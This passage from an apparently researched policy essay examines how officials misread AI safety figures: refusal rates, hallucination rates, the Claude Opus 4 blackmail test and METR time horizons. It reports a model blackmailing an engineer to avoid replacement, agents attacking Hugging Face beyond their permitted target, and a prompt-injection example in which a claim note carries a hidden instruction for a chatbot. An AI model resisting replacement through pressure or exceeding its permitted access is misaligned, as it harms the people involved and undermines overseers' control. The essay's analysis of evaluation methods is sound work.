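| They open the sections whose headings best match their question | Strong for websites, mixed for program code |
| They settle for an acceptable result near the front and miss a more relevant one further back | The good-enough simulation matched website users best |
| They leave a report sooner when other reports are easy to reach | Follows from Charnov's theorem, but the website and debugging studies did not vary it |
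| They take longer, or give up, when another developer uses unfamiliar headings | Researchers have counted headings but not timed readers |
| They read different parts depending on what they have to do afterwards | One small study of programmers |

*To fix or to learn?* (Piorkowski, Fleming and colleagues, 2015) is a small study of 11 participants. About half were asked to fix a bug, and the rest to learn enough to help someone else fix it. The two groups looked in different kinds of places for different kinds of information. An aide who has to brief a legislator resembles the participants who were learning, while a buyer who has to sign a contract is closer to those fixing the bug. If the result carries over, a safety report that suits one of them may serve the other badly. The study is too small to settle the question, but it is a good reason to run the experiment on officials and buyers.

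The prediction about unfamiliar headings matters most to anyone comparing developers, because headings vary widely. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) examined 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, and documents for five leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5. They found 947 different section names. Usage information appeared under 97 of them, evaluation under 52 and training under 38. Even licence information, one of the most standard parts of software, appeared under eight.

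These numbers overstate the problem for someone reading system cards. Most of the documents were short model cards from many different developers, while a buyer comparing three system cards will see only three sets of headings. The researchers also grouped the names by similarity, so "usage" may cover both instructions for running a model and advice on suitable uses, which a buyer would want to keep separate.

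However, the leading developers emphasise different things. According to Mamirov and colleagues, xAI's card for Grok 4.1 concentrates on refusals, resistance to attack and dual-use risk, while Anthropic's card for Claude 4.5 goes into agents, "reward hacking" (scoring well on a task by cheating) and the model's welfare. A reader who has learned to find something in one card has to start again with the next, so T_B in the formula stays high however many cards they have read.

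A section can also contain less than its heading suggests. About 65% of the Hugging Face cards had something on safety evaluation, but it was often superficial. If readers adjust their expectations as they go, as in the good-enough simulation, a few superficial safety sections could lead them to skip the next one, even if it is excellent.

Scent also depends on what the reader already knows. A procurement officer who worries that a stranger could trick the council's chatbot will get little from the heading "Prompt injection" without knowing that the term describes this risk. In *Interactive Model Cards*, Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) showed ten specialists in machine learning, language technology and AI ethics several versions of a model card, and asked them to consider their own needs and those of less technical readers. Some complained of jargon, and a user research director who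 wanted more direction said, "Tell me what to look at". The director works with technology professionally, and model cards are much shorter than system cards, so less technical readers of system cards probably need even more direction.

### Where the comparison may fail

Readers don't actually calculate rates, as Pirolli and Card acknowledged in 1995. They wrote that people usually settle for a choice that is good enough, and they treated the best possible strategy as a description of what people might adapt towards. The website results support this view, since the simulation that settled for good-enough choices did best.

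Still, the two ways of reading lead to different advice. Suppose the buyer in the example has a second free hour and no more reports to read. A buyer who maximises should go back and read a methods section, since that is the best use of the hour. A buyer who wanted a good-enough answer already has one and will stop. More time or a shorter card would help only the first buyer. To help the second, an agency would have to raise the standard for a good-enough answer, for example with a purchasing form that buyers cannot complete without stating which safeguards were on during the tests. Nobody has established which kind of reader is more common among policymakers and deployers, and the same person may read one way on an ordinary day and the other way under a deadline.

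A more serious problem is that safety judgements have no obvious end point. The website users were looking for a particular page and the programmers for a particular fault, so researchers could describe the target in advance. Bryant points out that intelligence analysts often work on badly defined problems, where their goals change as they learn and the value of a piece of information is hard to state. Judging a model's safety poses the same difficulties. If researchers cannot measure the gain from reading separately, they can explain any decision to stop by saying that the reader expected little from the next page, which makes the theory impossible to refute. They could avoid this by planting a decisive fact in a mock system card, moving it between headings, and recording who finds it and what they decide.

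Safety reports also differ from an animal's food patches because the developers who arrange them want to sell the model. Developers write the headings, choose the order and decide what goes in the summary. A developer whose model resists known attacks but often fails against a trained attacker could put the first result in the summary and the second in an appendix called "Adaptive evaluation". Both results would be public, but if readers follow scent as website users do, few would reach the second.

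There is little direct evidence that developers do this on purpose, and it would be hard to tell apart from ordinary editing, since every summary has to leave something out. Specialists and journalists who read the whole card limit what a developer can gain by burying a bad result, but the incentive remains. Mamirov and colleagues raise a similar worry about their own system for scoring documentation. Safety evaluation and critical risks make up 45% of the marks, so a developer could write those sections for the score and neglect the rest. The researchers reply that their system gives more marks for detailed content than for headings alone. That helps with empty sections, but a detailed result in an appendix would score just as well as one that readers will see.

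Search tools help readers find sections faster, but that doesn't necessarily lead them to read the methods. Suppose the buyer with six reports gets a tool that finds any section in one minute. A results table now yields 5 units in 6 minutes, or 0.83 a minute, and a methods section yields 12 in 31 minutes, or 0.39 a minute. Both rates have improved, but the table's is still about twice as high, so the buyer reads all six tables first, in 36 minutes, and opens a methods section only if there is time left. Fu and Pirolli excluded searches from their larger test, so its results don't show how people divide their time when they have such a tool.

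A tool that answers questions could help more, because it can take the reader straight to the fact. Keyword search works poorly when a topic has 97 possible names, but AI models can match by meaning. Mamirov and colleagues used AI models to search the public documentation of 50 models and score it on a fixed list of topics for less than $3, although they did not check the scores against human readers. A buyer could ask an assistant whether the safety filter was on during the tests and get an answer in a minute or two, subject to the errors that AI-written summaries introduce. But the buyer has to think of the question first, and a specialist who spoke to Crisan and colleagues said that people without training in machine learning often do not know what to ask about a model or its data.

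## The steps from a test score to a deployment risk

A buyer who has found the right score still has to work out what it implies for their own product. In a hypothetical example, a city's benefits office wants a chatbot to answer residents' questions, and picks a model that refused 98% of harmful requests in its developer's tests. The office will connect the model to its guidance documents and give it tools for looking up claims and booking appointments. An official concludes from the 98% score that the chatbot will be safe.

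### What counts as overgeneralization

Overgeneralization means extending a test result to other tasks, users or conditions without enough evidence that it holds there. The official does this by concluding from "the model refused 98% of these requests" that "our chatbot will be safe for our residents". The chatbot may be safe, but the 98% refusal rate is not enough evidence to conclude that it will be.

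Other mistakes can lead to the same bad decision. A test may not measure what it is supposed to, even for the model and requests tested. If its questions have leaked into a model's training data, the model may be remembering answers. This probably happened with GSM8K, a well-known set of school maths problems. The evidence is that scores fell when researchers wrote new problems of the same kind. Readers can also misunderstand a number, for example by taking the failure rate for one attempt as the rate for fifteen. An official could avoid all these mistakes and still overgeneralize. That official would need either evidence about the chatbot itself or a more modest conclusion, rather than a better test or a clearer label.

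The same score can support one claim and not another. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Claims About AI*, a Stanford guide for policymakers, recommend three steps. The reader decides whether a claim concerns something measurable, such as accuracy at arithmetic, or something abstract, such as intelligence. The reader then states the claim exactly, and checks whether the evidence supports it. For the last step they suggest five questions:

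| Kind of validity | What to ask |
|---|---|
| Content | Does the test cover all the relevant cases? |
| Criterion | Do its results agree with a standard already known to work? |
| Construct | Does it measure the quality intended? |
| External | Do the results hold in other settings? |
| Consequential | Does it take account of what happens when people interpret and use the results? |

Salaudeen and colleagues apply their method to GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions on which experts with doctorates score 65%. They judge that a high score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer such questions in biology, physics and chemistry. It gives weaker support to a claim about specialised science in general, since GPQA leaves out fields such as medicine and has no open-ended questions. It gives very little support to a claim about general reasoning. A model may well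 reason at graduate level, but showing this requires other evidence. Salaudeen and colleagues call their ratings subjective and concentrate on claims about ability. The method also suits safety, where people may use a measurable result, such as "refused 98% of these requests", to support the abstract claim that a model is "safe".

To get from one to the other, the benefits office has to accept five premises:

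1. The score is correct for the configuration tested.
2. The test measures the quality it names.
3. The deployed system matches the tested one.
4. Real users and attackers resemble those in the test.
5. The failures counted are the ones that matter in this use.

If the office were 90% sure of each of the five premises, and the premises were independent, it should be only 59% sure that all of them hold. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, since a developer who is careful about one is likely to be careful about others. A false premise makes the 98% a weaker reason to think the chatbot safe, but doesn't show that it is dangerous.

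### Whether the score is correct

The best reason to accept a published score is that other people can often check it. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compares some of its rankings with those from HELM, an earlier large benchmark study. On ten of the 14 shared benchmarks, the average correlation was 0.74, where 1 means an identical order. This is encouraging, but the studies shared only three models.

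On the other four benchmarks, the correlation was just 0.25. Desai and colleagues think the cause was formatting. Unlike HELM, they had not shown the models example answers first. The scoring program needed an exact match to an expected label, so a model could lose marks for writing a correct answer in the wrong form.

Refusals are harder to mark than labels. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) used a language model to judge responses, then worked out how the results would have differed with a simpler program that looks for typical refusal phrases. The simpler program would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. For example, if the model in the benefits office's example answered a harmful request with "I can't help with that, but people usually start by", followed by instructions, the simpler program would record a refusal.

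The office should therefore ask how the developer counted refusals. This is still the easiest premise to accept, because an outside tester can rerun the test and has a good chance of catching a marking error.

### What the test measures

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality it is said to measure. Refusal tests seem to have high construct validity, since the tester sends harmful requests and counts how many the model refuses. This measures refusal much more directly than a multiple-choice quiz measures "fairness". Desai and colleagues also found that tests of over-refusal (refusing legitimate requests) behaved as their designers intended. Models that refused more harmful requests tended to do worse on them.

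But different refusal tests often rank the same models differently. Desai and colleagues grouped benchmarks by the quality each was supposed to measure, then checked whether benchmarks in the same group ranked models in a similar order. Tests of abilities such as reasoning usually did. For refusal and bias, the correlations between rankings varied widely and were often close to zero or negative. The benefits office's 98% may therefore depend heavily on which refusal test the developer chose.

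Tests rank models differently partly because their questions take different forms. The rankings from one multiple-choice refusal test were closer to those from other multiple-choice tests than to those from refusal tests with written answers. Across the reasoning, comprehension and refusal tests, sharing a scoring format was a better predictor of similar rankings than sharing a subject.

One question in BBQ, a widely used bias test, describes a man and a woman who often go to the gym together, and asks which is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that picks the man may be biased, or may just reason badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests, yet it is often the only bias result that developers report with a new commercial model.

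Desai and colleagues do not call the safety tests badly made. Refusal may have several parts, so that a model turns down requests about weapons but not requests for hate speech. Each test could then be sound, but "refusal" would be too broad a name for what any of them measures. Whichever explanation is right, the office can apply the 98% only to the kinds of request in that test.

Test makers often do little to show that their tests are valid. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues searched 46,114 papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 and found 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. 29 experts then reviewed those 445 papers.

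| What the reviewers found | Share |
|---|---|
| Papers that define the quality they measure | 78.2% |
| Definitions that are contested | 47.8% |
| Papers that give evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Papers that use statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results | 16.0% |
| Benchmarks made up of complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

These figures measure how often researchers justify their tests, not how often the tests are wrong. A test without a written justification may work well, and some of the evidence in the 53.4% was thin, such as a remark that the design reflects what users want. When two reviewers read the same paper, they agreed only moderately. The review also left out tests that companies released without peer review, which probably include many of those in system cards. Those tests could be better or worse, but outsiders have less to judge them by.

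### From the tested model to the deployed system

The benefits office will deploy the tested model inside a larger system, and there is good reason to think most of the model's behaviour will carry over. Gringras tested six leading models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and inside three kinds of scaffold, the software that organises a model's work. In two of the three scaffolds, the models' average safety score changed by less than one percentage point. A deployed model may also consult a collection of documents, a set-up known as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (2025) reports that models ranked in mostly the same order for safety with documents as without them.

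Averages can hide large differences between models, however. Gringras's third scaffold splits a task among several copies of the model and combines their answers. It lowered the average safety score by 7.3 points, or about one extra bad answer in every 14. On a test of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 16.8 points in this scaffold and Llama 4 gained 18.8. Much of the average drop probably came from the scaffold removing the multiple-choice options when it split up the questions, so the models may have been no less safe. But a buyer could not have predicted either model's change in sycophancy from its score without the scaffold. None of the four benchmarks measured refusal of harmful requests, so these results are only indirect evidence about the chatbot.

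*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) provides more direct evidence on documents. It tested five open models on 346 harmful questions under four conditions. The table gives the percentage that each model answered accurately, so a lower percentage is generally safer.

| Model | No documents | Documents containing the answer | Documents on the topic, without the answer | Unrelated documents |
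|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 |

All five models revealed far more when the documents they were given contained the answer, even though those documents came from Wikipedia. Automated safety judges rated fewer responses as harmful than the table might suggest, because accurate answers aren't always dangerous. By their count, Qwen was the third safest model without documents and the least safe when the documents contained the answer.

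A benefits office is unlikely to have files on explosives, but it may well have a staff manual explaining how investigators spot false claims, which would be useful to someone planning to make one. The office can leave that manual out of the chatbot's collection, and the low figures for unrelated documents suggest that this would help. It is unclear how far the results apply to leading commercial models, since Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested only small models. They avoided commercial models because asking the questions would have broken the providers' terms of service.

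Tools add another difference. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) examines models that can carry out simulated financial transactions, using ordinary tasks and no attacker. It distinguishes what a model says from what it tries to do and what it brings about, because an audit of the text alone can miss the other two. For example, the chatbot might tell a resident that it cannot cancel someone else's appointment when it has already done so, and a refusal test based only on the text would count this as a pass.

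### Test prompts and real people

Test requests are often far more malicious than anything a benefits office will receive. A tester asks outright how to build a bomb, while most residents want to know when a payment will arrive. A model that handles hundreds of malicious requests in a row should handle ordinary traffic more easily. This argument is fair, especially for crude misuse.

It works less well for ordinary people with ordinary problems, who may get worse answers because of how they ask. Gringras cites IatroBench, a study that presented the same clinical case as either a patient's question or a doctor's consultation. All five models that the study could compare gave the patient less information than the doctor. A resident who writes "they stopped my money, what do I do" may likewise get a poorer answer than a caseworker who asks about the suspension of a payment.

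Residents also write in many languages and ask follow-up questions. Desai and colleagues limited their collection to single-exchange tests in English, or at least in Latin characters, partly to keep the work affordable. Bean and colleagues found that 40.7% of benchmarks included tasks made up for the test, such as questions about fictional conversations. There are good reasons for these choices, but a score from such tests is weak evidence of how a model would handle a long conversation in Arabic with a worried parent.

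Attackers also look for weaknesses specific to the system, which a set of test prompts may miss. *Risky-Bench* (2026) tests agents on everyday assistance tasks and gives attackers different degrees of access. Significant risks appeared even with weak attackers, and grew substantially when attackers could reach the agent's tool outputs, memory or controls. The tests also found failures that AgentHarm, an earlier benchmark, had missed. In the benefits office, a resident who can add a note to their own claim could hide an instruction in it for the chatbot to read later. Testing the chatbot on a list of harmful questions would not show whether it follows such an instruction.

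### Which failures count

Some failures matter to every deployer. If a city's chatbot helped a resident plan an attack or harm themselves, that one case could do more damage than thousands of wrong answers about opening hours. This risk is the best reason for the benefits office to care about the refusal score.

The office's most common failures will probably be of other kinds, such as giving the wrong deadline, revealing a neighbour's claim or turning away someone with a legitimate question. *RAG-Safety-Bench* covers none of these. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out legal and medical advice because harm in those areas is poorly defined and depends heavily on context, and they left out privacy because their documents were public. Both decisions make sense for a general benchmark, but a benefits chatbot mostly gives advice and handles private records.

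A high refusal score can even be a bad sign, because models with higher refusal scores tended to turn away more legitimate requests. Suppose the office is choosing between two models and has 20,000 conversations a month, one in a thousand of which includes a harmful request. These figures are also invented.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 98% | 90% |
| Legitimate requests refused | 2% | 1% |
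| Harmful requests answered each month | 0.4 | 2 |
| Residents wrongly turned away each month | 400 | 200 |

Model A has the better headline score. It gives 1.6 fewer harmful answers a month than the other model but wrongly refuses 200 more residents. It is therefore the better choice only if one harmful answer is at least 125 times as bad as one wrongful refusal. That could be true if the harmful answers concern weapons or suicide, but it is less likely if they are mostly rude jokes. Neither refusal figure covers wrong advice, which would reach 600 residents a month if the chatbot misstated a rule in 3% of conversations.

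### How people generalize from a few answers

Most officials will form an impression from what they have seen a model do rather than work through premises like these. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) measured how people form such impressions. People recruited online estimated how likely a language model was to answer a certain question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The study collected 18,972 of these judgements, using questions from 79 tasks in two large benchmarks, ranging from law and mathematics to logic puzzles.

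For most random pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. They saw no connection, for example, between a television sitcom and arithmetic. The connections they did see could mislead them. Some became more confident that Llama-2 70B could do simple arithmetic after it correctly worked out an economic quantity, but it then got the arithmetic wrong.

Vafa and colleagues explain how this can make a stronger model worse in use. Imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but not basic calculus. The second model is at least as good on every question. Users see that the first is limited and give it only arithmetic, which it always gets right. They trust the second with all three subjects, and if those are equally common, it gets a third of the questions wrong.

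To see whether real models have this problem, the team trained a small language model on the survey answers and used it to estimate what people would believe about eight models. It then scored how well those beliefs matched the models' actual answers, using

y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b),

where y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it does not, b is the person's estimated confidence that it will, and α is how much more a wrong answer matters than a right one. A person for whom α is 1 would use the model when at least 50% confident, and a person for whom α is 99 would wait for 99%. The team rescaled the results to run from 0 to 1, with higher scores for better matches. Four of the eight models are shown here.

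| Confidence required | Alpaca 7B | Llama-2 70B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.512 | 0.528 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.397 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.386 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.381 | 0.382 | 0.379 |

GPT-4, the strongest model, ranked first of the eight when mistakes mattered little and last when they mattered a great deal. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence.

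The reversal does appear in these numbers, but it is small, with only 0.013 between the best and worst models at the 99% level. The low scores at that level are more worrying. When α is 99, wrong answers dominate the formula, so the score is close to people's average doubt about the questions a model gets wrong. That doubt was below 40% for all eight models, which means people were on average more than 60% confident that a model would correctly answer questions it got wrong.

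The experiment differs from a real purchase. Respondents judged unnamed models without deploying them, and each saw just one answer before revising an estimate. A buyer knows the model's name and reputation and sees hundreds of results, which could increase or reduce overconfidence. The models in the experiment are also several generations old.

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with current models, but other studies have looked at the same habit. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, found that people expect AI to struggle with the maths problems that humans find hard, although ChatGPT's results on 414 maths problems had no relation to human difficulty. In a follow-up, participants made 60 choices between a human and an AI, with one set of tasks that suited the human and another that suited the AI. Even so, 34% ended up using the AI for everything when it had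 a name and a human-like manner, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a "black box". Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

People also carry their beliefs about an AI's accuracy from one kind of task to the next. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used a simulated assistant that was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel plans and 90% on questions about pictures. Participants whose estimate of the assistant's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher, even though accuracy on one task did not predict accuracy on another. Within each task, they updated their estimates from the assistant's results at about half the ideal rate.

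*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports a conflicting result. The researchers expected errors on easy diagrams to put people off more than errors on hard ones, but found no significant difference in an experiment with 577 people. So people do not always judge an AI as they would a person, and the effect may depend on the task.

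Carrying beliefs over from one task to another can mislead because a model's abilities don't always rise and fall together. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models as "jagged", meaning that they match experts on many hard tasks but fail on some that most people find simple. None of these experiments used safety results, so it is only a plausible inference that an official who sees a model refuse to explain bomb-making will also expect it to protect a neighbour's benefit records.

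### Guiding progress and certifying readiness

Many researchers would reply that this criticism asks too much of benchmarks, which are meant to show which models are better and whether the field is improving. In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo accepts both the criticism and the reply, and argues that they concern different uses of benchmarks. A benchmark used as a compass, to compare models or track progress, has to point in the right direction, while one used as a certificate has to show that a system is good enough, so the absolute level of its score must be meaningful.

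His best evidence comes from image recognition. In 2019 Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures. Models were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new sets than on the original, but their ranking hardly changed. The old scores were therefore a poor guide to how accurate a model would be on new pictures, but a good guide to which model to choose. For the benefits office, a score of 98% against a rival's 90% could be a sensible reason to try the higher-scoring model first. Almost everyone Hardy and colleagues interviewed used scores to compare models.

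The two uses also differ in who suffers from a mistake. A developer misled by a benchmark wastes a training run, while much of the harm from an official's mistake falls on residents, who had no say in the choice. Koyejo thinks regulators have the hardest task, because a company can run a pilot before it commits, while a regulator often needs evidence in advance and faces developers who will train their models towards whatever the rule measures.

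The compass argument is weaker for safety than for ability. Koyejo himself warns that a ranking can become unreliable when some developers train for a test more than others do, and that nearly half of widely used benchmarks no longer separate the leading models. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* found that adding documents mostly preserved the models' safety ranking, but *RAG-Safety-Bench* found that Qwen fell from third to last. Desai and colleagues often found that two refusal tests ranked the same models differently, so a buyer who relies on one test may choose a less safe model. Comparing models on several refusal tests would be safer.

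Better tests may eventually support stronger conclusions. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* describes ADeLe, a method that uses benchmark results to profile a model's broad abilities and predict how it will do on new tasks. That could help with tasks that no benchmark covers, but the profile does not show how a model will behave with a particular office's files and tools. Koyejo notes that certificates exist in narrow fields such as aviation and medical devices, but that nobody has a general one for AI systems in open-ended use. Gringras recommends testing every configuration separately.

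For the benefits office, that would mean a pilot with its own documents, tools and residents. If the chatbot used Model A from the example, 2,000 conversations would produce about 60 pieces of wrong advice and 40 wrongful refusals, enough to estimate both rates roughly. Only about two harmful requests would come up, so to judge how the chatbot handles them, the office would still have to rely on the developer's 98% figure or pay someone to attack the finished chatbot.

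## Headline numbers that are easily misread

A refusal rate of 98% means the model refused 98 of every 100 harmful requests. This is easy to understand, though it may be hard to apply to a benefits chatbot. Some other prominent figures are hard to understand, so a reader can misinterpret them before considering any of the five premises that link a test score to a deployment risk.

### A hallucination rate of 59%

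Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra a "hallucination rate" of 59%. A hallucination is a falsehood that a model presents as fact, so a reader could easily conclude that 59% of Astra's answers are false.

The true share is much lower. The rate comes from AA-Omniscience, a test in which models answer factual questions from memory and may decline to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives the formula:

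hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

Astra's 59% is the share of wrong answers among the questions it failed to get right, which also include those it declined or half-answered. To find the share of all questions that Astra answered wrongly, a reader has to multiply 59% by the share it failed to get right. For example, if Astra got 55% of all questions right, it answered about 27% wrongly (59% of the remaining 45%) and declined or half-answered the other 18%.

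Astra's accuracy is probably higher than 55%, because Artificial Analysis ranks it second on accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2, and the best earlier models scored between 66% and 68% on the same version of the test. If Astra's accuracy were 66%, it would have answered about 20% of all questions incorrectly.

Someone who already has an answer from Astra may want a third figure, the chance that the answer is wrong, which excludes questions Astra declined. At 66% accuracy, about 20 (23%) of the 86 complete answers Astra gives per 100 questions would be wrong. The same results can therefore yield 59%, 23% or 20%, depending on which questions are counted.

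The rate is also awkward for comparing models. Artificial Analysis publishes a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which readers can use to calculate the missing figures for two other models.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 11% |

Gemini 4 Carbon is the more cautious model by all of these measures. But if Fable 5.1 learned the answers to the 10 questions in every 100 that it now declines or half-answers, its hallucination rate would rise from 69% to 100%, even though it would make as many mistakes as before.

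At least one headline has misstated a hallucination rate. The full title of TokenFeed's *GPT-5.5 tops the charts* claims that the model invents 86% of what it knows. The article explains the figure correctly. GPT-5.5 answered 57% of questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 86% of the rest, or about 37% of all questions. The site has a comic tone, so the error may be deliberate, but many people read only the headline.

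Voronoi, a website that publishes charts, instead overgeneralized by presenting an earlier set of the results as what users meet in real deployments. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* describes a test of 6,000 questions that a language model generated from academic and industry sources. For the current version, the firm removed questions that had become too easy. Users ask easier questions than these, and many assistants can look up the answer. These two examples show that writers misread the rate, but they don't show how often officials or buyers do.

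A buyer who compares a developer's hallucination rate with an independent one may end up more confused. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the rate in OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, changed from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. OpenAI had used its own internal test. Six days after the launch, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) put the same model's rate at 51%. Readers have no good way to reconcile 4.2% with 51%, because OpenAI's system card gave "barely any details about the evaluation", not even the number of test items, as Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini.

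Both tests do show that the model improved. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a figure of 12.2% on OpenAI's test and 92% on Artificial Analysis's. Artificial Analysis described the change as "hallucinates half as much", which is fair because accuracy rose by only four points. For example, if Sol got 50% of the questions right, wrong answers would have fallen from 46% of all questions to about 23%.

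The conditional rate is worth keeping because it separates a model's tendency to give wrong answers instead of declining from its lack of knowledge. A benefits office, for example, would want a chatbot to decline to answer rather than misstate a rule. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported accuracy, hallucination rate and net score side by side when it launched the test, which is enough for a careful reader. For other readers, a safer wording would be: "Of the questions it failed to answer correctly, Astra answered 59% wrongly instead of declining to answer. That is about 20% of all the questions in the test." Calculating the figure in the second sentence would require Astra's exact accuracy.

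### An 84% blackmail rate

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude 4 describes a test in which Claude Opus 4 worked as an assistant at a fictional company. The model read emails revealing that a newer AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Testers had instructed it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Opus 4 tried to blackmail the engineer in 84% of runs, even when the emails suggested that the new system shared its values.

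Anthropic designed the scenario to leave Opus 4 only two options, blackmail or accepting its replacement. When the model had other options, it strongly preferred milder ones, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge.

It would be a mistake to conclude that Opus 4 blackmails people 84% of the time, or that 84% of companies using it should expect blackmail. The percentage is a share of the runs of one staged scene. To estimate how often the behaviour would occur in use, a reader also needs to know how often a model meets a similar situation:

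frequency in use = frequency of the situation × rate in that situation

If one session in ten million resembled the test closely enough for the 84% blackmail rate to hold, a billion sessions would include 100 such situations and 84 blackmail attempts. If the situation never arose, there would be no attempts. The test measures only how often the model attempts blackmail in a situation very like the staged one, and nobody had a good estimate of how often such situations occur.

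The finding came up the following month at a hearing of the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. *Congress Asks Better Questions*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, mentioned it in his opening statement. Neal Dunn, a Republican from Florida, later asked Clark about the finding and whether he should worry about an AI using his bank information against him. Clark said no, because Anthropic publishes this kind of research, and encouraged more of it. Dunn also asked about "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until something triggers hidden bad behaviour. Clark talked about testing for them, and Dunn replied that he was not sure he felt "a lot better".

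This is weak evidence that Dunn misread the number, because in Mowshowitz's account he didn't cite the 84% and asked what the test meant for him without assuming an answer. But it is a large step from a test of a cornered assistant in a made-up office to conclusions about a congressman's bank account, and Clark's reported answer did not help Dunn judge it. Publishing research is a reason to trust the publisher, but it doesn't show how often a model will face a similar situation or what it will do. Mowshowitz agreed with Clark's "no" but also complained that the answer did not explain why Dunn shouldn't worry.

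After the same hearing, Representative Haley Stevens sent Clark written questions, one of which exaggerated a test result. Its premise was that US models like Claude "consistently refuse" dangerous requests about biological weapons that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 would answer. Clark (2025), in *Testimony of Jack Clark*, corrected this by giving the counts. Of 24 expert-level questions that specialists had rated as concerning, an updated R1 refused 4, while two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12.

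Those numbers support the claim that Claude refused more often, but Claude refused only about half of the questions. Clark did not point this out, and the questions may differ from the ones Stevens had in mind. Still, readers can see that "consistently" is too strong because the reply gives the number of both refusals and questions. Reporting only "three times as many refusals as DeepSeek" would have been just as accurate, but readers could not have seen what share of the questions Claude refused.

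Researchers who build staged tests can fairly defend them as a way to find out what a model can do under pressure, not how often it will do it. Engineers who crash a car into a wall are not predicting how many drivers will hit walls. Before the test, a reasonable person might have thought that a commercial assistant would never try blackmail unless asked, and one clear case would have been enough to disprove that. Staged tests also let researchers compare models in identical conditions. Anthropic, for example, reported that Opus 4 resorted to blackmail more often than its earlier models did.

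When a test aims only to show that a behaviour is possible, "in most runs" would be enough, and a percentage invites readers to treat it as a frequency. The exact figure is useful mainly for comparisons, and it can change with details of the scenario, such as the values of the system that is due to replace the model. At least some bad behaviour in tests has had real victims. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a security evaluation, so it would be a mistake to dismiss every staged result as artificial.

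OpenAI has since turned that incident into a staged test, which checks whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its permitted target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its products, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. The comparison is encouraging, especially because the test copies something that happened. But these are rates on a staged test, so they don't show that Astra never exceeds its instructions or that 48% of Sol's users suffered an attack. OpenAI's sentence also mentions the missing safeguards only for Sol, so readers can't tell from it whether Astra ran without them too.

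A better summary of the blackmail test would be: "In a fictional scenario where its only options were blackmail or accepting replacement, Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 84% of runs. Anthropic designed the scenario to see whether the model would do this, and the result does not measure how often it would happen in ordinary use."

### A time horizon of five hours

Legislators worried about AI agents often want to know how much an agent can do without help. METR publishes a figure called the time horizon that seems to measure this. For Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, it was 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a very wide margin of error.

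To calculate it, METR collected about 170 tasks, mostly in software and AI research, and estimated how long each takes a skilled person, in many cases by paying people to do it. It then ran the models on the same tasks and fitted a curve to show how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. One way to write such a curve is

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^s),

where t is the time a person needs, s is how steeply success falls, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the chance is exactly 50%.

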